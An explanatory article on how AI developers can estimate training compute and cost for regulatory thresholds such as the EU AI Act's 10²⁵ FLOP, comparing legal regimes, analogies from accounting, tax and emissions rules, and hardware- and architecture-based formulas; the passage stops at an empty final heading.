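# Using reasonable estimates of AI training compute and cost when precise records are unavailable

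## Why do AI rules need compute and cost figures, and why are exact ones often missing?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model. During training, computers run the model on a very large number of examples and gradually adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. This work consists of additions and multiplications, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Nvidia's H100 chip, for instance, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half that speed, a single H100 would need about 640 years to perform 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and 10,000 of them would need a little over three weeks.

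Several governments now use training compute to decide which AI developers must take on extra legal duties. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold may have to assess the model's risks, publish safety documents or report serious incidents. Some rules add a threshold in money. Somebody has to supply a figure to compare with each threshold, but often nobody has an exact one.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

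Lawmakers care about what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm, but capabilities are hard to define in law. The European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible. It chose compute instead because it combines the size of a model and the number of its training examples into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily.

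The evidence for the link is good in the aggregate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs were clearly better at predicting the next piece of text. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper that is also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, add the practical advantages: regulators can put a number on compute, they can have that number early in a model's life, and outsiders can check it. A company that rents out chips knows roughly how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model itself. (Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not independent endorsements.)

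Outside checks are possible but, for now, uncommon. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

Compute is also a poor guide to any single skill. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. The link between compute and capability may also be weakening. According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, pre-training, the long first phase on general data, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers now get much of their improvement from later phases and from data that other models write, and rules often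 fail to count that work. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts compute as one of several triggers for testing a model directly, and only until measures of capability mature. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics. All of this supports using a threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, since crossing it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

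Training cost serves a similar purpose, though less directly. Large training runs are expensive, so high spending suggests high compute. It also suggests which firms are best able to bear the burden of compliance.

### The thresholds and their status

The EU uses two compute thresholds with different legal weight. The EU AI Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, but a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

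The American figures are more uniform. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's March 2026 amendments to its RAISE Act borrow their categories of developer from California's law, SB 53. In Congress, Representative Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), combines the same compute figure with spending and revenue thresholds.

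South Korea also has a compute threshold, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives as a cumulative 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Reaching it is not enough, because a system must meet all of several criteria, including being state of the art, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. (ZwillGen gives the figure in operations "per second", which is a speed, but the rule concerns a total.) Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the combined test should cover very few models. The decree that sets out the details took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

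| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it means | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Model is probably general-purpose | In use; not binding | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | In force | EU AI Act |
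| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Frontier model" | In force | DWT |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties from $500 million in yearly revenue | "Frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | DWT |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | "High-performance AI" with safety duties | In force | Cooley |
| US FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties from $1 billion and again from $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, each with a revenue test | "Frontier model"; "large" and "very large" frontier developer | Bill of July 2026 | US House of Representatives |

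The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is the oldest figure in the table and the most disputed. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary, through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶, arguing that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was on the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold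 a looming test* (2026) said that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

The compute threshold in Article 51 has not changed since then. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, changes Article 50 and Article 56 but nothing in between. No delegated act appears to have followed. Wrong figures now matter more because enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the Commission can now impose fines.

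### How exact figures go missing

A developer can calculate its compute quite accurately if it owns its chips, has finished training and kept full logs, but much AI development does not meet these conditions.

The most basic obstacle is timing, because the law often requires a figure before an exact one exists. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this some weeks before the main training run starts. New York's law and the FRONTIER bill both cover a developer that has only started training a frontier model. At that point the figure is a forecast, since the run may stop early or go on longer than planned, and the chips may run slower than their rated speed. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, and gives unfinished training as its example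 of why they are needed.

Some of the computing used to develop a model may have happened on another company's machines. The Allen Institute for AI published the details of how it trained its model Tülu 405B, and Erben and colleagues describe the process. In one part, a pool of external models answers a set of prompts, another capable model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the answers, and Tülu is trained on pairs of better and worse answers. A developer who buys such a service receives the text and a bill, but usually isn't told how large the seller's model is or how many chips it runs on.

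The same problem arises when a developer builds on a base model that someone else trained. Under the European Commission guidelines, the new model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to produce the pre-existing weights (the trained parameters). The second developer therefore needs a number that only the first can know, and published accounts are usually partial. Erben and colleagues tried to estimate the compute Meta used for supervised fine-tuning, a later training phase on example answers, of its model Llama 3 405B. They took the number of training steps from Meta's report, assumed an average length for the examples and guessed how many examples went into each step. They arrived at about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of the pre-training figure. This is probably accurate enough to show that the phase was small, but they call it an educated guess, even though Llama is among the better-documented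 models. Among companies that had released models specialised in reasoning, they found that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.

Even a company that owns its hardware may lack exact figures. A large cluster rarely serves one training run from start to finish. Evaluations, abandoned experiments and other teams' projects run on the same machines, and the cluster's total chip-hours include all of them. Separating them requires records for each job, which a company may not have if it had no legal reason to keep them. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies' internal estimates may be less formally documented and less traceable than a regulator would want. The problem is likely to be worst for older models. A model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, so its developer may have to reconstruct a run that ended before any such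 rule applied. The Commission had to fill similar gaps when it set the 10²³ figure. For one image model, the public documentation gave 200,000 chip-hours, and the Commission assumed that the chips had run at half their peak speed.

### How much was used, and what counts

All of these are doubts about measurement, meaning how many operations a given activity took, and better records or methods would reduce them. A second kind of doubt is about definition. Records cannot settle which activities belong in the total.

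The training compute of AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, depends heavily on whether the definition includes the practice games. According to Erben and colleagues, the search that produced each move in a practice game took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training the network on that move took about 10¹¹, so including the games makes the total more than 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues would include them, because the games were tailored to the program's current state and would be much less useful for training a different program.

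The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To assess systemic risk, it uses cumulative training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release. A developer can therefore have two correct figures for the same model, one to compare with 10²³ and a larger one to compare with 10²⁵.

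The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum agree on several points about how to count training compute. Both count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Both exclude recomputation, which repeats some calculations to save memory, because it adds operations without improving the model. They also exclude failed experiments and discarded versions. When a developer merges separately trained models into one, both include the compute used to train the original models.

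Standards differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has written. The AI Act's preamble includes this generation in cumulative compute, so the Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Forum's brief has no rule on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for generated data that depend on the current state of the model in training, but not for data that other projects could reuse. The FRONTIER bill lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, and does not mention synthetic data. A developer that relies heavily on private synthetic data could therefore have a much higher compute total under the EU rules than under the US bill,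 for the same model.

The choice about distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the output of a stronger "teacher", may have the largest consequences. The Commission's final guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, though an earlier draft reportedly counted it. Compute used to generate private training data for the student with the teacher still counts, but it is usually small compared with the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on everything that counts toward the student. Under the final guidelines, the student is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the teacher's training counted, the student's total would be more than five times the threshold.

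## When may a developer estimate instead of relying on records?

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers should be "permitted (and often expected)" to use reasonable estimates when precise information is "not practically attainable". This is the fourth of their seven principles. They argue that some imprecision is inevitable because developers cannot always measure exactly what went into a model. If a regulator counted only documented compute, anything without a record would drop out of the total, and the developers with the poorest records would report the lowest figures.

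Hardly anyone disputes that developers may sometimes use reasonable estimates. As Casper and colleagues point out, the Frontier Model Forum and the Commission's draft guidelines also accepted them, and the disagreement is over which activities to count. It is harder to decide when a developer is justified in estimating.

### What "not practically attainable" requires

Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that queries another company's closed model. The developer can plausibly estimate the compute from what it knows about the service and the market price of compute. The words "often expected" mean that the developer cannot enter zero for a million purchased answers just because the seller keeps the true figure secret.

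The word "practically" means that a developer may estimate even if it could obtain an exact number through extraordinary effort. It must presumably make some effort, such as asking the supplier, but the paper doesn't define how much is enough. It suggests that regulators or standards bodies publish guidance on suitable methods and tolerable errors.

The paper also doesn't say at what point in time to apply the test. Suppose a developer deletes its training logs in March and has to report its compute in June. It had the precise figure until it deleted the logs, but can't recover it by June. If the regulator considers only what is available in June, the developer may estimate simply because it deleted its logs. A workable test has to cover the records the developer could reasonably have kept, as well as those it still has.

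### The Commission's more permissive rule

The European Commission lets providers choose any method of calculating compute, so long as they judge, to the best of their ability, that the result is accurate within the permitted margin of 30%. Even a company with complete hardware logs may instead calculate its compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

Even the best-documented total for training compute is an approximation, according to Erben and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds*, because chip drivers, software compilers and hardware instruction sets all affect the number of operations that chips perform. A "record" of training compute is usually recorded chip-hours multiplied by a measured rate of use. If every figure is an estimate to some degree, a rule that separates records from estimates will be hard to apply, and a limit on error may be more useful.

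The phrase "best judgement" is the weakness, because it leaves the developer to decide whether its own estimate is good enough. As a safeguard, the Commission requires providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and to describe in a notification any approximations they made where precise information was lacking. A regulator could combine the Commission's limit on how wrong an estimate may be with Casper and colleagues' limit on when a developer may estimate. It would then catch a developer that picks a rough method because it gives a lower figure than the logs.

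### Forecasts before training

EU law makes some estimates unavoidable, however good a developer's records are. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before it finishes, or even starts, training the model.

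According to the Act's preamble, providers can know early that a model will meet the threshold because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute in advance. The European Commission therefore concludes that providers should estimate cumulative training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it falls short, they must keep monitoring their actual and expected compute during training and throughout the model's lifecycle, which includes the provider's own further training after release.

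A developer's forecast of chip speed can determine whether a planned training run is expected to exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company reserves 10,000 H100 chips for 24 days. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the run will use about 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. At 50%, it will use about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. Both rates are plausible before the run starts, and the company will learn the actual rate only as training proceeds.

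How sure must the provider be? The Act refers to what "becomes known", but the Commission thinks a notification may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". That is a lower bar than knowledge in the ordinary sense. Erben and colleagues ask for clearer standards on this point and set out how a developer's certainty grows:

- Three to twelve months before training, it has an approximate parameter count and knows the most compute it could have available, but the total is still very uncertain.
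- Two to six weeks before, small-scale experiments give it a more reliable figure.
- In the last days or weeks, it settles the configuration and commits the chips.

Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the developer commits its resources. Their dates for this point differ somewhat. In a table they put it between a few days and two weeks before training, but in the summary they suggest an initial notification three to four weeks before. The study relies on limited public information about how companies plan, so none of these dates should be given much weight. The point may also disappear if companies move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model without a distinct start or end. In that case, Erben and colleagues would tie the notification to when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

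The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it, and can also designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. He says the requests show that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

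### Why the figure is missing

Neither the Commission's margin nor Casper and colleagues' principle depends on why there is a gap in the records. The reason should matter, because a developer can avoid some gaps but not others.

**The figure does not exist yet.** A developer may use a forecast before or during a training run because there is no other option. Once the run has ended, the developer should replace the forecast with a figure based on the actual chip-hours and amount of training data. Since the developer writes both the plan and the forecast, it could aim for a number just under the threshold. The Commission's demand for continued monitoring limits that tactic, because a forecast that turns out too low leads to a notification anyway.

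A developer is justified in estimating a figure that a supplier holds if the supplier has refused to share it, or if asking would plainly be futile. Estimating is harder to justify between close partners, who can agree to share such figures when they sign their contract. Casper and colleagues go further and treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so under their definition a partner's records are the developer's own.

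A company that modifies an existing model may have to compare its own compute with the original developer's, which it may be unable to find out or even estimate. The Commission's guidelines provide fixed thresholds for this situation, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The company should use the actual figure if it knows it, an estimate if it can make one, and the fixed threshold only if it has neither.

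**A developer may estimate when an exact record would be too burdensome to produce.** Erben and colleagues report that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and they consider it unwieldy to submit a log for each chip. They would accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve) and the total running time. This loses very little accuracy, since the averages come from the same machines.

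They would also excuse developers from tracking minor activities in detail if these add up to less than 20% of total compute. For the model Tülu 405B, they estimate that one late phase of training on pairs of better and worse answers used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. Detailed records of that phase wouldn't help determine whether the model crosses a compute threshold. But a developer can't know that an activity is small without estimating its compute, and it may as well add that estimate to the total. Leaving out up to a fifth of the compute would bias every total downward. A developer can therefore justify using a rougher figure for an activity that is burdensome to track, but not omitting the activity.

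**Failing to keep the figure** is the hardest case to excuse. Erben and colleagues argue that compute is so expensive that any major developer will carefully track what it spends and how efficiently its chips run, which makes estimates easy to produce internally. If they are right, a large company that claims to have no idea how much compute it used for training is either badly run or not being frank.

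The argument is inferred from the price of compute, and Erben and colleagues say that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. The argument is also less convincing for small models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²³ FLOP, where the Commission begins to regard a model as general-purpose, would cost about $70,000, which a firm could easily spend without setting up special accounts.

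The AI Act has also left developers with less excuse for missing records. Its Annex XI, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, requires technical documentation to include the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the "known or estimated" energy consumption. It doesn't add "known or estimated" for compute, which suggests that the legislators expected providers to have that number. They can't have meant to forbid estimates of compute entirely, since Article 52 depends on forecasts. Still, a provider that started training after these duties began to apply in August 2025 had fair warning that it would need the figure.

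Developers should have more leeway with older models. If a model was already on the market when the EU's rules took effect, the European Commission doesn't require retraining where information about the training data is unavailable or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve. It does want providers to disclose and justify these cases. The allowance concerns data and copyright, but the same approach would suit compute logs that a company discarded before any law required them.

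Even a developer who carelessly failed to keep records has to estimate, because otherwise there would be no figure. Someone must then bear the uncertainty, and accountants, tax courts and environmental regulators have dealt with versions of the problem of who that should be for decades.

### Fair value in accounting

Casper and colleagues compare estimates of compute with "fair value" in financial accounting, the price at which a company could sell an asset in an orderly transaction. The international standard, IFRS 13, ranks the inputs to such a valuation in three levels. Level 1 consists of quoted prices for identical assets in an active market. Level 2 covers other observable inputs, such as prices of similar assets. Level 3 covers inputs that cannot be observed in a market, including the company's own assumptions. A company must use observable inputs as far as it can, and the whole valuation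 takes the level of its lowest-ranked significant input. Level 3 valuations require the most disclosure.

The ranking would transfer well to compute. Logs of the training run would rank highest, followed by invoices and published specifications, and guesses about the size of a supplier's secret model would rank lowest. A developer with good logs would have to use them, which is stricter than the Commission's rule and closer to Casper and colleagues' test. If any important input were a guess, the whole total would also be marked as uncertain, however exact the rest looked.

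The comparison fails because the two quantities differ in kind. Fair value is the price in a sale that hasn't happened, so no record of it could exist, and a company that uses a Level 3 valuation isn't at fault for lacking one. The compute used in a completed training run is a fact about the past, so records of it could exist. IFRS 13 therefore applies fairly well when a developer is forecasting compute or a supplier keeps the figures secret, but it offers no guidance on a company that threw its records away.

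### Lost receipts in tax law

The American case *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930) dealt with expenses that were real but unrecorded. George M. Cohan, a Broadway performer and producer, claimed to have spent $55,000 on business travel and entertainment over two and a half years, but had kept no account of it. The Board of Tax Appeals allowed him nothing, because it could not tell how much he had spent. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court, held that Cohan had clearly spent something, so the Board should approximate the amount as closely as it could. In doing so it could, if it chose, lean heavily against a taxpayer "whose inexactitude is of his own making".

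Both parts of that ruling apply to a developer without logs. A missing record doesn't make the amount zero, and the person responsible for the gap shouldn't benefit from it. Estimates became less acceptable, however, once the law specified what records to keep. In 1962 Congress decided that taxpayers were abusing deductions for travel and entertainment, and required adequate records or corroborating evidence for them.

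A taxpayer, however, wants a high figure for expenses, so a tax authority can punish poor records by allowing no deduction. A developer near a threshold wants a low figure for compute, so counting undocumented compute as zero would reward it. To penalize the developer for poor records, a regulator has to assume more compute, and the equivalent of refusing the deduction would be to presume that the model crossed the threshold. Another difference is that a tribunal made the estimate in *Cohan*, whereas the developer makes it under the Commission's guidelines.

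### Gaps in emissions data

Emissions trading is a closer parallel, because the polluter, like the developer, gains from a low figure. In the EU's system, companies must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. When data are missing, the EU's monitoring regulation (Implementing Regulation 2018/2066) requires the operator to fill the gap with a conservative substitute, chosen to avoid underestimating emissions. The operator needs a written procedure for this, approved by the authority. Within limits, the regulation also lets an operator use a less accurate method if the better one would cost more than the improvement is worth.

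These rules suit both activities that are too costly to record and those whose logs went missing. Erben and colleagues already recommend something similar for when several programs share a chip. Current tools can't measure how much of the chip's capacity each program uses, and the programs may work with numbers of different lengths. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so Erben and colleagues would assume the shortest format in use and accept that this may overstate the total.

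Emissions rules cover emissions that have already happened, at a plant with an approved monitoring plan, and they offer little help with a forecast. They also put a price on every tonne, so an operator that overestimates its emissions by 5% pays for 5% too many allowances. A 5% overestimate usually does a developer no harm unless it carries the developer over a threshold, where the full set of duties applies.

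The US emissions rules for power plants (40 CFR Part 75) add a graduated penalty. Plants measure their emissions continuously, and the rules prescribe a substitute value for each hour without valid data. The value depends on the length of the gap and how reliably the monitor has worked over roughly the past year of operation. For sulphur dioxide, "recent readings" in the table below means the last 720 hours of valid data.

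| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | Substitute value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | The same average, or the 90th percentile of recent readings if higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | The same average, or the 95th percentile of recent readings if higher |
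| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest recent reading |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

A plant whose good monitor fails briefly is barely penalised, while one that neglects its monitor soon has to report more pollution than it emits. This gives operators a reason to maintain their equipment without requiring anyone to prove bad faith. A similar scale could work for a large training run, which lasts for months and produces a steady stream of measurements. It would not work for data bought from a supplier, because there are no measurements from neighbouring hours to fill the gap.

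The harshest step would also be severe for compute, where its natural equivalent is to assume that the chips ran at full peak speed. Chips usually achieve between 20% and 60% of peak speed when training language models, according to Erben and colleagues, so the substitute would be about 1.7 to 5 times too high for the missing period. Suppose a company trains a model on 4,000 H100 chips for 60 days at 45% of peak speed, and loses 15 days of logs. The logs for the other 45 days add up to about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company fills the gap with its average rate, the total is 9.2 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. If it assumes peak speed for the missing days, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

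Such a harsh default is defensible only if the developer can override it with better evidence. Often it can, because the parameters can still be counted in the finished model. If the developer also knows how much data it used, it can estimate the compute for the whole run without hardware logs.

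## How is the compute of a developer's own training run estimated?

A developer that trains a model on its own chips can estimate the compute in two ways. The hardware-based method uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. The architecture-based method uses the model's size and the amount of text it processed. The European Commission lets providers use either, and its guidelines give a formula for each.

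### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and L is the length of the run in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve.

The software that assigns jobs to machines normally records N and L. Chip-hours, which combine the two, are safer to use than a headline number of chips, because the number in use often changes during a run. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Italian company Engineering Group trained a small language model. Pre-training took about 23 days on up to 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Running all 512 throughout would have used about 283,000 chip-hours, but the actual total was about 235,000.

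Under the European Commission's guidelines, when the number of chips changes, a developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. A developer should do the same when utilisation changes. Ciarfaglia and colleagues did this for four phases of training, using the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, and found that their model's training compute was far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

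| Phase | Chip-hours | Average utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varies, below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | About 250,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

Applying the pre-training figure of 21% to every phase would have raised the total by only about 4%, because the later phases were short. The error would be larger for a developer that spends much of its chip time on later phases.

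H comes from the chip's data sheet and depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit format. In FP8, an 8-bit format, the peak is 1,979 trillion, according to Nvidia. Operations count equally in both formats, so an hour of FP8 training at 40% utilisation counts as twice as much compute as an hour of BF16 training at the same utilisation.

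Most training runs mix formats. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the format of the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the computation. If the developer changes that format partway through, each part of the run needs its own H. Many data sheets also list a second peak that is twice as high, which can be misleading because it applies only when half of the parameters in each small group are zero. Developers don't normally train large models that way.

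For a cluster with different types of chip, the Commission uses an average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. With 6,000 H100s at 989 trillion FLOP per second and 2,000 A100s at 312 trillion, H is about 820 trillion. The average is accurate if all the chips run for the same time at similar utilisation. Otherwise, calculating each type separately is better.

Some chips can't reach their advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with cheaper chips, reports that a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's L40S reached about 270 trillion FLOP per second, three quarters of the advertised 362 trillion. The same kind of test on another chip, the 5060 Ti, reached 108% of the supposed peak. A wrong peak figure doesn't affect the compute estimate if the developer measures utilisation against the same data sheet, because an H that is too high is cancelled out by a U that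 is too low. The error remains if the developer borrows U from a different type of chip.

### Which utilisation to use

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to get right, partly because people use the word for different quantities. Common monitoring tools show the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy 100% of the time and still achieve only 40% of its peak speed, so a developer that entered 100% as U would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

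Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. To measure it, a developer records how many tokens (words and fragments of words) the cluster processes per second, multiplies this by the operations needed per token, and divides by the chips' combined peak speed.

Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. If these take up too much memory, the developer can discard them and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which adds about a third to the operations. A run with an MFU of 30% would then have a hardware FLOP utilisation of about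 40%.

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave recomputation out of the total. A developer whose chips had more memory could produce the same model without it. The right value for U is therefore MFU, which also excludes recomputation, and Erben and colleagues use it. The Commission's formula refers only to "GPU utilisation", but because the Commission excludes recomputation, MFU is the right value there too.

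The distinction can matter in one phase of training and not in another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model from the American company Reflection. Reflection needed no recomputation in pre-training, so the two measures would be about the same for that phase. It used full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long texts, so the measures would differ there.

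### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For most language models, this comes to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the work that each parameter does for each token:

1. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. This takes 2 operations.
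2. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how a change in the parameter would affect the error, so that it can correct the parameter. This takes another multiplication and addition, or 2 operations.
3. The program also calculates how a change in the incoming value would affect the error, because the layer before needs this for its own corrections. This takes 2 more.

The correction adds almost no compute, because it happens only once per batch. In Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a batch contains 16 million tokens. The formula also leaves out minor operations such as normalisation, which keeps values within a workable range. For one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

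D counts a token every time the model trains on it. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were unique, because it repeated its better data. Counting only the unique tokens would understate the compute by 42%. In another of the Commission's examples, the model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

### When the factor of 6 is wrong

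**Mixture-of-experts models** contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so P must be the number of parameters used for one token, called active parameters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters, a third of the EU threshold, but would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, seven times the threshold, with all the parameters. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Erben and colleagues specify active parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that compares the compute of published models, also uses them.

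**Long texts** add work that the formula leaves out. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token draws on the tokens before it through a process called attention. This takes operations that involve no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text. The extra work can be worked out from the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token:

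- On average, a token has half of the text before it. Comparing the token with an earlier one and drawing on that one's content takes about 4 × width operations, so the forward pass adds about 2 × length × width in each layer.
- The backward pass takes twice as much again, which brings the total to 6 × length × width.
- A typical layer has about 12 × width² parameters, for which the formula already counts 72 × width² operations.

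Attention therefore increases compute by a fraction of about length ÷ (12 × width). The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67% for texts of 131,072. Erben and colleagues report that long texts made up only about 5% of its training. Their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the simple formula. For Beam, attention accounted for only about 2% of pre-training operations, partly because most of its layers attend to at most the previous 512 tokens.

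The Commission's test for when the compute used for attention is small enough to ignore seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the text, but the derivation above shows that the comparison should be with the model's width. In practice the test rules out nothing, since a model with a billion parameters would pass even on a text of a billion tokens.

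**Frozen parameters**, which a developer leaves unchanged while training the rest of the model, each need 4 operations per token instead of 6, because the program doesn't calculate corrections for them. They each need only 2 if no earlier part of the model is being trained, because the program then doesn't have to pass the error back through them. If a company adds 1 billion trainable parameters throughout a frozen model of 70 billion and trains them on 10 billion tokens, the compute is about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, whereas 6 × P × D would give 4.3 × 10²¹.

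**Reinforcement learning** requires a different calculation. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for generating each token in a forward pass, 2 for a second forward pass through a fixed reference copy of the model, and the usual 6 for training on the token. The total is 10 per parameter, or 8 if the method uses no reference copy. With a million prompts, 16 answers to each and 5,000 tokens per answer, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10²² FLOP. The developer has to know how many tokens the model generated, including those in answers discarded before training, because generating each one still takes 2 operations per parameter.

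Some model designs need their own count. Many image models, for example, apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so their compute depends on the picture's size as well as the number of parameters. Software called a FLOP profiler can count the operations in such cases.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that the factor could fall from 6 to 0.16 for BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Using 0.16 would greatly understate BitNet's compute. They get it by dividing 6 by BitNet's energy saving, but the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of how much energy they use.

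### Two models worked both ways

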